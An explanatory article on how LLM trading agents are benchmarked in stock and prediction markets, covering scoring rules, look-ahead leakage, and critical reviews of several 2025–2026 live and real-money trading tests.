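# Testing AI agents as traders: live and replayed benchmarks in stock and prediction markets

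## How a trading test works and how the answer can leak into it

A trading agent is a program that repeatedly gives a language model the state of a market and of an account, and carries out the orders the model returns. Researchers test such agents by letting them trade for days or months and then checking what happened to the account. Some tests use stock markets, and others use prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, notes that thousands of agents funded by their users already trade in production, while researchers are still working out how to test them. The main difficulty is that a market's past is on record. A poor agent can look skilled if its model was trained on text about the test period, or if its search tool returns news published after the simulated date.

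Older finance benchmarks for language models mostly consist of separate questions. In FinQA, for example, a model reads part of a company report and works out a figure from it. The model answers once, and its answer doesn't affect the next question. In a trading account, earlier trades limit later ones. An agent that puts $900 of its $1,000 into one stock on Monday has $100 left to act on Tuesday's news unless it sells, and selling costs money. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), which introduces a live trading test with simulated money, reviews ten earlier finance benchmarks. In six of them, no action depends on an earlier one, and only two require the agent to manage a portfolio of several assets.

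### The decision loop

Yu and colleagues write the task in symbols that fit most trading tests, give or take the details. At step t the agent receives three things: its holdings qₜ (how many units it has of each asset, cash included), the prices pₜ, and some context cₜ, which is mostly news. The account is worth vₜ, the sum of each holding times its price. The agent replies with a target allocation aₜ, a list of fractions that add up to one. Then the market moves. The software values the old holdings at the new prices,

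vₜ₊₁ = qₜ · pₜ₊₁,

and trades until the account matches the target, so that each asset's new holding is

qₜ₊₁ = vₜ₊₁ × aₜ / pₜ₊₁.

The new holdings, prices and news go back to the agent, and the loop starts again.

An account holds $500 in cash and five shares priced at $100 each. The agent asks for 80% in the stock and 20% in cash, and the price then rises to $110. The account is now worth $1,050, so the 80% target is $840 of stock, or about 7.6 shares, and the software buys about 2.6 more. The agent gained $50 because it held five shares while the price rose. A simulator that filled the same order at the old price would have given it eight shares before the rise and a gain of $80. The test result therefore depends partly on the rule for filling orders, which has nothing to do with the model.

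Other tests take orders instead of target fractions. In Wang's stock test, the model submits a list of purchases and sales after every fifth market close, or an empty list to keep its current holdings. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) calls the model every five minutes and lets it look up prices and positions before it places or cancels an order.

The market half of this loop runs independently of the agent. An agent that browses the web or writes code changes what it sees next, for example by clicking a button that opens a page or editing a file so that a test passes. As Yu and colleagues point out, such environments respond predictably, and a program can search through branches of possible actions. A trading agent changes its own account but not the market. Its feedback is late and noisy, so a profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether a purchase was sensible. The market's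 independence also makes testing easier. If prices would have been the same without the agent, researchers can test any number of agents on one recorded week and calculate what a different choice on the same day would have earned.

That only holds for small orders. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes up the price the buyer pays. Yu and colleagues assume their trades have no such effect because they picked heavily traded assets. Wang adds a cost to each order equal to the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of average daily volume, and caps orders at 1% of that volume. For a stock that typically moves 2% a day, an order at the cap costs an extra 0.2%. A formula like this adjusts the price of the order itself but leaves out how other traders would have responded, which Arora and Malpani list among their simulator's omissions. This probably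 matters more on prediction markets, where there is often little on offer at any given price.

### Shares, event contracts and the order book

A share is part-ownership of a company. It has no end date and no fixed payout, so in a test lasting a few months, the holder's gain or loss depends mainly on the price other people will pay for it. A portfolio is everything an account holds, including cash.

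An event contract has an expiry date. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, a "Yes" contract typically pays $1 if the event occurs before that date and nothing otherwise. A "No" contract pays the reverse. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these contracts in the United States. Trading volume on the exchanges registered with it exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

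Suppose a Yes contract costs 60 cents. A trader who gives the event a 70% chance expects 70 cents back, a profit of 10 cents, and wants to buy, while one who gives it a 50% chance expects to lose 10 cents by buying and would rather sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and traders read 60 cents as a probability of roughly 60%.

It is only rough, partly because a contract has two prices at any moment. *Bid Price/Ask Price*, a glossary entry from the SEC, the US securities regulator, defines the bid as the highest price a buyer will pay, the ask as the lowest price at which a seller will sell, and the spread as the difference between them. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of prediction-market designs, that many trading screens show a single number, either the last sale price or the midpoint between bid and ask, so the displayed prices of an event's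 possible outcomes need not add up to $1.

The order book is the list of all standing offers. Suppose it holds bids for 100 contracts at 58 cents, and asks for 50 contracts at 61 cents and another 200 at 63. A taker, who accepts standing offers at once, would buy 100 contracts by paying 61 cents for the first 50 and 63 cents for the rest, an average of 62 cents. An agent that estimates the probability at 61.5% would expect a profit at the 59.5-cent midpoint but a loss at the 62-cent average it would pay. A maker posts an offer, perhaps to buy at 59 cents, and waits. The maker gets a better price, and often a lower exchange fee, but the order may never fill, or may fill just after bad news, when nobody else wants the contract.

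Traders can also sell their contracts to anyone before the event. As Rahman and colleagues explain, event contracts are interchangeable, whereas a bet with a bookmaker is tied to the person who placed it. An agent can therefore buy at 60 cents, sell at 75, and profit from a good guess about the price even if it is wrong about the event.

Whoever holds the contract when the outcome is known receives either $1 or nothing. The outcome depends on the contract's wording. Rahman and colleagues describe a dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit by a given date, after he appeared in a jacket with chest pockets and matching trousers, an outfit journalists hesitated to call a suit. An agent trading such a contract has to forecast both what will happen and whether it will be ruled to meet the contract's terms.

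### The scores

Most trading tests report the same few numbers, including cumulative return and maximum drawdown. Suppose an account starts at $1,000, climbs to $1,200, drops to $900 and finishes at $1,050. Its cumulative return is the change from start to finish as a percentage of the starting value, here 5%. Its maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak, here 25% (from $1,200 to $900), and shows a loss along the way that the return doesn't.

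The Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe, combines gain and variability in one figure. It is the average return minus the return on a risk-free investment such as a Treasury bill, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. An account that averages 1.5% a month while bills pay 0.3%, with a standard deviation of 4%, has a monthly ratio of 0.3. Analysts usually quote the ratio per year by multiplying the monthly figure by the square root of 12, which here gives about 1.04. A few weeks of trading give only a rough estimate of the ratio, and it has other limitations. The CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* notes that it penalises upward and downward swings equally and that negative values are uninformative. For example, if two accounts both trail the risk-free rate by 1% a month, the one with a standard deviation of 2% scores −0.5 and the one with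 5% scores −0.2, so the more volatile account looks better.

Forecasts of events have a score of their own. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The square is there for a reason. If a forecaster believes b and states p, the expected score works out as

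(p − b)² + b(1 − b),

which is smallest when p equals b. With a true belief of 0.7, stating 0.7 costs 0.21 on average and stating a confident 1.0 costs 0.30. Nobody gains by exaggerating.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were hedging to suit existing scoring systems. The original version adds up the squared gaps for every option, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale the 0.7 forecast scores 0.18 or 0.98, twice the figures above. Readers therefore have to check which version a benchmark uses before comparing scores. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts together scored 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

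Some recent benchmarks convert the Brier score into a Brier Index. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses a version that subtracts the square root of the average Brier score from 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Perfect forecasts get 100, and a forecaster who gives every event a probability of 0.5 gets 50.

Live forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench and FutureX (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *FutureX*) score a model's answers to separate questions about future events, without giving it an account to manage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several of the best systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. However, the institute last collected the human forecasts in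 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

Forecast accuracy of this kind does not determine trading returns. A system that repeats the market price gets the same Brier score as the market, which may be excellent, but it has no reason to trade. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 forecasting competition as earlier evidence that predictive skill and profitable decisions are different things. To profit, a trader has to disagree with the price, be right, and bet a sensible amount at a price that is actually available.

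### How the future gets in

All of these scores assume that the agent did not know what would happen next. Look-ahead is any information from after the moment of decision that reaches the agent or its simulated trades. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it reaches a language model, and each needs a different fix.

One kind of leak, a memory leak, comes from the model's weights. A current model asked who will win the 2022 football World Cup will answer Argentina with near-certainty, because its training data include reports written afterwards. Memory leaks can be harder to spot in finance, because the model need not recall a date or a price outright. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a headline about a government loan to Kodak. The share price rose by as much as 318% on the next trading day, and the press covered the episode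 for a long time. A model trained on that coverage has learned to associate the announcement with the jump. If it is given the headline and asked whether the stock will rise, it can answer yes and offer a reasonable argument that doesn't show where its confidence came from.

The answer can also leak through what the agent reads during the test, which is called a retrieval leak. A search can return an article written after the decision date, or an old web address can lead to a page that someone has since updated. Wang notes that many stock tests match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with that day's 16:00 closing price, so an agent that trades at the close has read news from five minutes after it.

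Whether an agent may see a document depends on when the document was published, not on when the event took place. Wang and colleagues pose a question on July 1, 2026 about British economic growth in the second quarter. The quarter was over by then, but the statistics office did not release its estimate until August 13. An agent may use anything public before July 1, including other people's predictions of the figure, but must not see the figure itself.

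Strictly controlling which documents an agent sees does not affect what the model remembers from training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) makes this point about financial backtests, where the usual protections all control the model's inputs and leave its weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues say flatly that no environment can remove what a model learned in training.

A live test deals with both channels because the outcome does not yet exist on the day of the decision. It may use real money or paper trading (simulated money at real prices). Live tests are slow. FutureX entrants receive weekly question sets and wait about two weeks for the results, as *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes, and a trading test needs months. Nobody can repeat a live test either, so a model released next year cannot trade the days on which this year's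 models were ranked. The same paper leaves three models out of its ForecastBench comparison because they would have answered after the deadline, when a search could have turned up the actual outcomes.

A replay feeds recorded data to the agent in time order. It can be repeated, so every model faces the same days, and researchers can change one thing, such as the news, and run the test again. A replay of years before a model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data are said to contain nothing, offers plenty of data, including booms and crashes, but the model may remember them. A replay that starts after the cutoff avoids this problem but is usually short. Wang gives the example of StockBench, a stock-trading test that keeps to the months after its models' cutoffs and so has only a small sample from a single market. Such a replay also becomes unreliable for newer models. A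 model whose training data stop in June 2026 can't remember that July, but a successor trained on data up to December might.

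## Live trading with simulated money

In a live test, the agent decides before the outcome exists, so the outcome can't leak to it. Several research groups ran such tests in 2025, giving language models live prices, live news and simulated accounts. LiveTradeBench, by Yu and colleagues, covers the most models and includes a prediction market as well as stocks.

### A day in LiveTradeBench

Each model manages two separate accounts. In the first, it starts with $1,000 and can hold cash, which earns nothing, and shares in 15 large American companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Walmart and ExxonMobil. In the second, it starts with $500 and trades ten contracts on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders pay in cryptocurrency. Yes and No count as separate holdings, so the ten contracts provide 20 assets besides cash. The questions include whether the US would enter a recession in 2025 and whether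 Sundar Pichai would leave as head of Google. The software drops contracts whose prices have barely moved, which gives the agents something to trade but skews the selection towards volatile contracts.

Every trading day, the software writes the model a prompt with current prices, up to ten days of earlier prices, and Google News headlines with short extracts from one to three days before. The prompt also lists the account's recent allocations and its return so far. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software stores these past observations and pastes them into each new prompt as the agent's memory.

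The model replies with a brief explanation and its target allocation, such as 25% in Apple, 35% in other stocks and 40% in cash. No fraction may be negative, so the agent can't bet on a stock falling. It can bet against an event by buying No, but it may not hold Yes and No on the same question.

The software then applies the rebalancing rule from the first section. With v⁻ for the account's value just before these trades and v for its value just after, the rule implies

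vₜ₊₁ = v⁻ₜ₊₁.

This equation has no term for fees or for the spread between bid and ask. An agent can sell everything and buy something else every day, and the trades themselves cost it nothing. If trading cost a fraction c of the amount traded, and the agent traded a fraction u of its account, the equation would be roughly

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − cu) × v⁻ₜ₊₁.

Suppose an agent trades a fifth of its account every day for 50 days. If each trade costs 0.02% of its value, which is plausible for large American stocks, the agent loses 0.2% of its account to costs. If each trade costs 2%, or one cent on a 50-cent contract, it loses about 18%. The missing costs therefore matter little for the stock results but could greatly change the Polymarket results.

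In a sample prompt that Yu and colleagues publish, a real buyer of Yes on the recession contract would probably have paid about 40% more than the listed price. The prompt lists Yes at 5 cents and No at 93 cents. One of the two must pay $1, so anyone who could buy both for 98 cents would make a certain profit. The listed prices are therefore more likely bids, at which a holder could sell. An offer to buy No at 93 cents amounts to an offer to sell Yes at 7 cents, so the buyer would probably have paid about 7 cents for Yes.

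Yu and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out trading costs may overstate returns, especially for agents that trade often. Omitting them may also distort the ranking. The Polymarket prompt tells the model to buy only if its probability estimate differs from the price by more than the cost of trading. A model that follows this instruction misses small gains that a model ignoring it makes, because no costs are deducted.

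### Fifty days and 21 models

The published run lasted from August 18 to October 24, 2025, which Yu and colleagues count as 50 trading days. They gave the same prompts to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. All 21 stock accounts grew, by between 1.8% (Qwen3-235B-Thinking) and 6.3% (GPT-4.1). On Polymarket, only four of the 21 accounts made money, and returns ranged from -57.6% (Qwen3-235B-Thinking again) to 20.5% (Claude Sonnet 3.7).

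The results table has no passive baseline, meaning an account that buys once and then holds, even though the goal in the stock prompt is to beat something like an equal split among the available assets. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by a little over 5% over the same period. The average stock account gained 3.6%, and only GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o3 clearly beat the index. The comparison is rough, since 15 stocks are not the whole index and most agents kept some cash, but the gains in all 21 accounts mostly reflect a rising market.

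A single day's results can mislead. On October 10, Amazon and Nvidia each fell by more than 4% and every agent lost money. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least because it had moved more of its account into cash beforehand. But over the whole run it gained only 1.95%, the second-lowest stock return of the 21. Holding cash probably reduced its return during the rest of the run.

Annualised volatility ranged from 9% to 13% for the stock accounts and from 30% to 167% for the Polymarket accounts. The Polymarket accounts swing more widely because many contracts are cheap, so a small price change can be a large percentage gain or loss. In the sample prompt, the recession contract rises from 5.5 to 6 cents in a day, a 9% gain for anyone who holds it.

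At that level of volatility, even the Sharpe ratio is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 lost 13% on Polymarket and still had a positive ratio of 0.14, because the ratio uses the plain average of daily returns. An account that gains 50% one day and loses 40% the next has an average daily return of +5% but has lost 10% of its money.

The Polymarket balances are also weak evidence of whether the agents forecast events correctly. The contracts that Yu and colleagues name ran until the end of 2025, but the test stopped in October, so the final balances depend on market prices on October 24. An agent that correctly bought No could still finish with a loss if the price of Yes had risen by then.

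One case study, of a contract on whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire in 2025, has a similar problem. On October 13 most agents switched from No to Yes after two news items, one of them a remark by Zelensky that the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The price hardly moved and they made nothing. On October 17 Zelensky visited the White House, most agents bought more Yes, and the price rose the next day. Yu and colleagues call the first episode an overreaction and the second better-grounded reasoning. But the agents did much the same thing both times, buying Yes after hopeful diplomatic news, and the main difference was how the price moved afterwards.

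Success in one market did not carry over to the other. The models' Sharpe ratios on stocks and on Polymarket were almost uncorrelated, and GPT-4.1, the best stock trader, lost 34% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues also compared returns with scores on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket.

The second figure is weak evidence that better chat models are worse traders. With 21 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eleven. The near-zero figure for stocks is also weak evidence that general ability doesn't help. If luck accounts for most of the differences in return over 50 days, returns would correlate weakly with even a good measure of ability.

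Yu and colleagues also conclude that models built for long reasoning gain no advantage in trading, citing DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and o3. The first two did poorly on stocks, but o3 had the second-highest stock return of the 21 models.

### Do the agents merely guess?

Yu and colleagues delay each agent's positions to test whether it responds to the market or picks its allocations at random, since its return alone can't show this. For each day, they calculate what the agent's holdings from k days earlier would have earned. The old holdings should do about as well as the new ones if the allocations are random, and worse if the agent responds to useful information.

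With a delay of k days, the return on day t is

rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = qₜ₋ₖ · (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ) / (qₜ₋ₖ · pₜ).

The cumulative return CR⁽ᵏ⁾ comes from multiplying together all the daily factors 1 + rₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, from t = k to t = T − k − 1, and subtracting 1. The test statistic is

Δₖ = CR⁽ᵏ⁾ − CR⁽⁰⁾,

and a negative value means that the delay hurt. Yu and colleagues tried delays of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days. On Polymarket, the average return fell by about 2% as the delay grew. On stocks it improved by 0.03% with a two-day delay and got worse with longer ones. They conclude that the agents do not act randomly.

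The formula as printed is flawed because the delayed return covers only T − 2k days, while the undelayed return covers all T. With 50 days and a delay of 16, it compares 18 days with 50. If an agent buys shares on the first day and never trades again, its holdings never change, so a delay should make no difference. But if it earns 0.07% a day, about the average in the stock test, the formula gives 1.3% for the 18 days and 3.6% for the 50. Δ is then −2.3 percentage points, which wrongly suggests that the delay reduced the agent's return.

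On Polymarket the bias should go the other way. The average account there lost 22%, so leaving out 32 of the 50 days should shrink the loss and make the delay look helpful. That makes the reported drop harder to attribute to the bias. Either the delay did real harm, or the published results come from a calculation that differs from the printed formula. The code for the delay test would show which is right, but the code overview in the project's public repository, ulab-uiuc's *live-trade-bench*, lists no module for it. Comparing the delayed and undelayed positions over the same days would remove the bias.

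The same overview does list a mock agent that makes random decisions. Running a few hundred such agents through the 50 days would test for guessing more directly by showing how often chance alone produces a 6% gain.

Even with equal spans, the delay test measures only timing. An agent that picks good stocks and holds them shows no effect, even though its choices aren't random. A simple rule such as "buy whatever rose yesterday" might show a clear effect without any understanding of the news.

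### Separating the agent from the model

LiveTradeBench puts every model into the same agent, so it can't show how much the agent's design matters. DeepFund, an earlier live test introduced in *Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation. It gave nine models live stock data published after each one's training cutoff, and even strong models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money. According to *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the test ran for only 24 days on five stocks, so each model made only 24 decisions per stock.

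Qian and colleagues built Agent Market Arena to vary both the agent design and the model. They combined four designs with five models and ran all 20 pairs from August 1 to September 30, 2025. InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past trades. TradeAgent imitates a trading firm, in which analysts pass their findings to researchers, who debate them, and a trader makes the decision. HedgeFundAgent has sub-agents modelled on well-known investors, and managers that combine their signals. DeepFundAgent adapts the DeepFund design and remembers earlier changes to its portfolio. Once a day, each pair chose to buy, sell or hold each of four assets: Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. All the pairs read the same daily news summary.

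For example, an investor who bought Tesla stock on the first day and kept it gained 46.9%.

| Agent design | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 33.0 | 40.8 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 28.9 |
| TradeAgent | −4.3 | −38.7 | 21.9 | −6.6 | −5.4 |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 | −29.2 |
| DeepFundAgent | 13.9 | −5.5 | −8.0 | −15.4 | −7.0 |

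Each row shows the effect of changing the model, and each column shows the effect of changing the design. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design matters more. On Tesla, the gap between the best and worst design for a given model averages 58 percentage points, compared with 30 between the best and worst model for a given design.

HedgeFundAgent accounts for much of that difference. On each of the four assets, its results are identical to two decimal places for all five models. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to its many sub-agents, which they say even out the differences between models. That might make results similar, but probably not identical over two months of daily trading. It seems more likely that the model had no influence on the final trades, or that the results were recorded incorrectly. Without HedgeFundAgent, the gap on Tesla is 42 points between designs and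 40 between models. Design may still matter somewhat more, since five models will usually spread wider than three designs, but the evidence is much weaker than it first looks.

Another problem is that the scoring rule gives no return for holding a position. It multiplies the day's price change by 1 for buy, −1 for sell and 0 for hold, even though Qian and colleagues describe "hold" as keeping the current position. An agent that bought Tesla on August 1 and then chose "hold" every day would get one day's return and miss the rest of the 46.9% rise. DeepFundAgent with Gemini 2.0 Flash has a return and a volatility of exactly zero on Bitcoin, which is what this formula produces for an agent that chooses "hold" every day.

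Unlike LiveTradeBench, Agent Market Arena reports a passive baseline, buy-and-hold, and the results against it are mixed. None of the 20 pairs beat it on Tesla, two did on Bitcoin, and only HedgeFundAgent did on Ether. Most beat it on BioMarin, which fell by 6.9%. *When Agents Trade* nevertheless concludes that agents consistently outperform buy-and-hold. Jimin Huang, one of its authors, said in an interview with AI Street, *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets*, that no current system shows consistent improvement over buying and holding. His statement fits the results better, especially since the test leaves out trading costs.

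### Hourly trading and agents that search for themselves

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent decide what news to look for, whereas the tests above supply the news. The agent receives only its holdings, current prices and tools for searching the web, reading financial news, looking up prices, doing arithmetic and placing trades. *AI-Trader* tested six models on the Nasdaq-100 stocks every hour and on 50 large Shanghai stocks every day, from October 1 to November 7, 2025. A shorter test in November covered ten cryptocurrencies.

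On the American stocks, MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 8.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.1%. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, gained 1.9%, and the other three models did worse. In Shanghai no model beat the index. All six lost money on cryptocurrencies, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 lost less than the index. Fan and colleagues infer that agents can beat highly liquid markets, such as the American one, more easily. Results from three markets over a few weeks can't establish that, because the markets also differed in price movements, how often the agents traded and the number of assets available.

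Fan and colleagues present these as live results, but some of the American ones were probably replayed. sfwn's copy of the *AI-Trader* code page, which has a leaderboard dated October 24, shows five models without MiniMax-M2 and lists hourly trading as a planned feature. But the published results include hourly trading by MiniMax-M2 from October 1. The search tool's description also mentions the "current simulated time", which a purely live test would not need.

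The interpretation of one of the study's main examples depends on whether the run was live or replayed. On October 10, the day of the sharp fall, DeepSeek-V3.1 found a report that Donald Trump was threatening large tariffs on Chinese goods. It cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the account to 70% and moved money into safer companies and cash. This was a quick response to news if the run was live. But if it was a replay, articles about the crash were already online when the agent searched, and the example is convincing only if the date filter kept all of them out.

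*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports another hourly contest, on American stocks and funds, which ran from November 19, 2025 to January 9, 2026. Each agent started with a simulated $10,000 and could search for financial data and news. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained about 4.3%. Jiang and colleagues call it a paradox that Claude and GPT-5 did worse than DeepSeek despite higher average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

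Jiang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's and Claude's returns to repeating the market's consensus and losing focus when there is too much news. They base this on four market turning points that they picked after the contest. The two models sold during an early fall and missed the recovery, which would account for their returns whatever the reason for selling. If prices had kept falling, the same sales would have looked prudent. Jiang and colleagues also compare the agents with two human investors, Bill Miller and Cathie Wood, using funds that gained about 10% and 8% to represent them. Seven weeks of returns from two well-known funds are very weak evidence about human investors in general.

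The tests give conflicting results about which models trade well. GPT-5 had the third-highest stock return of 21 models in LiveTradeBench, but it returned less than QQQ in AI-Trader and lost money in the contest by Jiang and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.1 came second of six in AI-Trader but sixteenth in LiveTradeBench, although the two tests overlapped for more than three weeks in October. This may be partly because LiveTradeBench offers 15 stocks and supplies the news, while AI-Trader offers 100 and makes agents search for it. Luck may explain just as much, and a later analysis of the error bars on such returns suggests how large its effect could be.

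### Each day happens only once

Because live days can't be repeated, a model released in 2026 can't be tested in any of these contests. Running it on the autumn of 2025 would be a replay, where memory leaks and retrieval leaks are possible again.

Live tests of newer models therefore cover different dates. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a live test that began in April 2026 with ten agents, each starting with $100,000. *PortBench* (2026) includes a live run of six models, among them Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.1, over 12 trading days in July 2026. A return from those 12 days can't be compared directly with one from LiveTradeBench, because the market was different. Subtracting an index's return helps a little, but an agent that favours technology stocks will still look good in a month when those stocks do well.

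A better solution is to keep older models running next to the new ones and compare them on the days when both traded. This works only while developers still offer the old models and researchers keep paying for them. Long-running public tests are meant to provide that continuity, and Huang told AI Street that his group plans to run Agent Market Arena indefinitely. But projects change, and by May 2026 AI-Trader had become a platform where agents publish trading signals, copy each other's trades and trade with simulated money, according to *What Is AI-Trader?* (2026).

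The same limit applies to experiments on a single model. To learn whether a different prompt would have helped, or whether the same prompt would give the same result twice, researchers have to run every version side by side from the first day. Qian and colleagues could compare 20 combinations because they started all of them on August 1; one added in September would have missed the first month.

Researchers can still run some checks later. Anyone with the price records can calculate what a passive account would have earned, and the delay test needs only the agent's recorded holdings. Researchers can also subtract estimated trading costs, although they can't know which orders a real market would have filled. But they can't tell from the records what the agent would have done with different news, because the model would have to make the decision again.

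## Live trading with real money

LiveTradeBench fills every order at the listed price and charges no fees. On a real exchange, an order goes through only if somebody takes the other side, and the trader pays fees. To test language models under those conditions, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American exchange for event contracts, from January 12 to March 9, 2026.

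The agents could trade 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as the daily high temperature in New York, the Nasdaq-100 and the Super Bowl. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the software sent each model the current bids and asks, the settlement rules, its holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. Before trading, the model could search the web and keep notes for later calls. It could spend at most 15% of its account on any one market. Zhang and colleagues call this cap a compromise, because a model that correctly spots a bargain should be able to bet more on it.

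### Valuing a position at the bid

At any moment an account holds some cash and some contracts whose outcome nobody knows yet. *Prediction Arena* values those contracts at the bid, or selling price:

V = C + Σ Qₚ × Bₚ,

where C is the cash, Qₚ the number of contracts in position p and Bₚ their current bid.

Suppose an agent spends $1,500, the most the cap allows at the start, on 3,000 contracts at 50 cents, and the best bid is 48 cents. The account is worth $10,000 if the contracts are valued at the purchase price, but $9,940 if they are valued at the bid, because the agent would get only $1,440 for selling them. Traders on Kalshi close a Yes position by buying No, and the exchange then pays $1 for each matched pair. When the bid for Yes is 48 cents, No costs 52 cents, so the agent would pay $1.02 for each $1 pair and lose $60 in total. If it opened and closed the same position ten times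 while prices stayed the same, it would lose $600, or 6% of its account, but a test that valued and sold contracts at the purchase price would show no loss.

Valuing a contract at the bid can be too strict for an agent that holds it until settlement, since that agent never has to sell. But the agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, so the selling price mattered for most positions.

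### Six losing accounts

All six accounts lost money, with final returns between −16.0% and −30.8%. Together the agents made 2,916 trades, and 700 of their positions reached settlement. The second-phase returns in the table can be calculated from the other two return columns.

| Model | Return to Feb 14 (%) | Return from Feb 15 (%) | Final return (%) | Trades | Settled positions won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
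| GLM-4.7 | −7.2 | −9.5 | −16.0 | 361 | 30.9 |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −4.4 | −16.3 | −20.0 | 424 | 51.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9 | −9.8 | −20.5 | 452 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2 | −20.2 | −25.9 | 886 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | −7.0 | −30.5 | 664 | 28.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8 | −5.4 | −30.8 | 129 | 15.4 |

Grok 4.20 led at the end of the first phase, and GLM-4.7 finished first overall. In the second phase alone, the order nearly reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, the two worst models up to February 14, lost the least, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.20 lost the most. Apart from the change in first place, the final ranking looks fairly stable only because it includes the losses from the first phase.

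Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread in returns to differences in accuracy and discipline rather than luck, but the reversal makes that hard to accept. The reversal may partly reflect how much each agent traded, since they mention that some of the second-phase differences came from whether agents decided to keep trading.

Grok 4.20's results depended heavily on the test dates. In an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi, before January 12, it gained 10.9%. In the main test, its account climbed to $11,555 by February 6, so if the test had stopped then, Grok would have had two profitable runs in a row. On February 11, it lost 9% in less than six hours when several related positions settled against it, and it finished with $7,999.

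The share of settled positions won is also a poor measure of forecasting. An agent that buys contracts at 20 cents needs to win one in five to break even before fees, while one that buys at 80 cents needs to win four in five. GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third of its settled positions and still had the best final return. Grok 4.20's 55.2% win rate in its earlier run should be compared with the average price it paid, not with the 50% random baseline that Zhang and colleagues use.

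Trading costs may explain much of the loss. The six accounts lost $14,368 over 2,916 trades, or about $4.93 per trade. If the bid is 49 cents and the ask is 51, a buyer pays 2% more than the midpoint. At that spread, trades averaging about $250 would produce the whole loss before fees, even if the agents' forecasts were as good as the market's. Comparing the agents with one that makes random trades of the same size and frequency would show how much of the loss came from costs and how much from bad judgement.

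People lose money on these exchanges too. Most Kalshi users end up competing against professional traders, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis showing that more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on those elections. Neither finding gives a percentage return to compare with the agents' results, but a model that loses money on Kalshi isn't necessarily worse than a typical human user.

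### Why the losses on Polymarket were smaller

The same six models also traded real money on Polymarket from February 9 to March 9, losing 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over what they say were the same four weeks, and conclude that platform design substantially changes outcomes.

The Kalshi loss of 22.6% doesn't fit those dates. The six Kalshi accounts had lost 13.8% on average by February 14 and 24.0% by March 9. To lose 22.6% from February 9 onwards, they would have to have been down less than 2% that day and then lost about 12% in five days. That is very unlikely, because Gemini 3 Pro had been losing money since its second day and Grok 4.1 Fast had already lost 5.8% and 6.6% in single sessions in early February. The 22.6% is closer to the average loss over the full 57 days, though it doesn't match that either. From February 15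 to March 9, the six accounts together lost about 12% of their remaining money, which is a fairer comparison with Polymarket's 1.1%.

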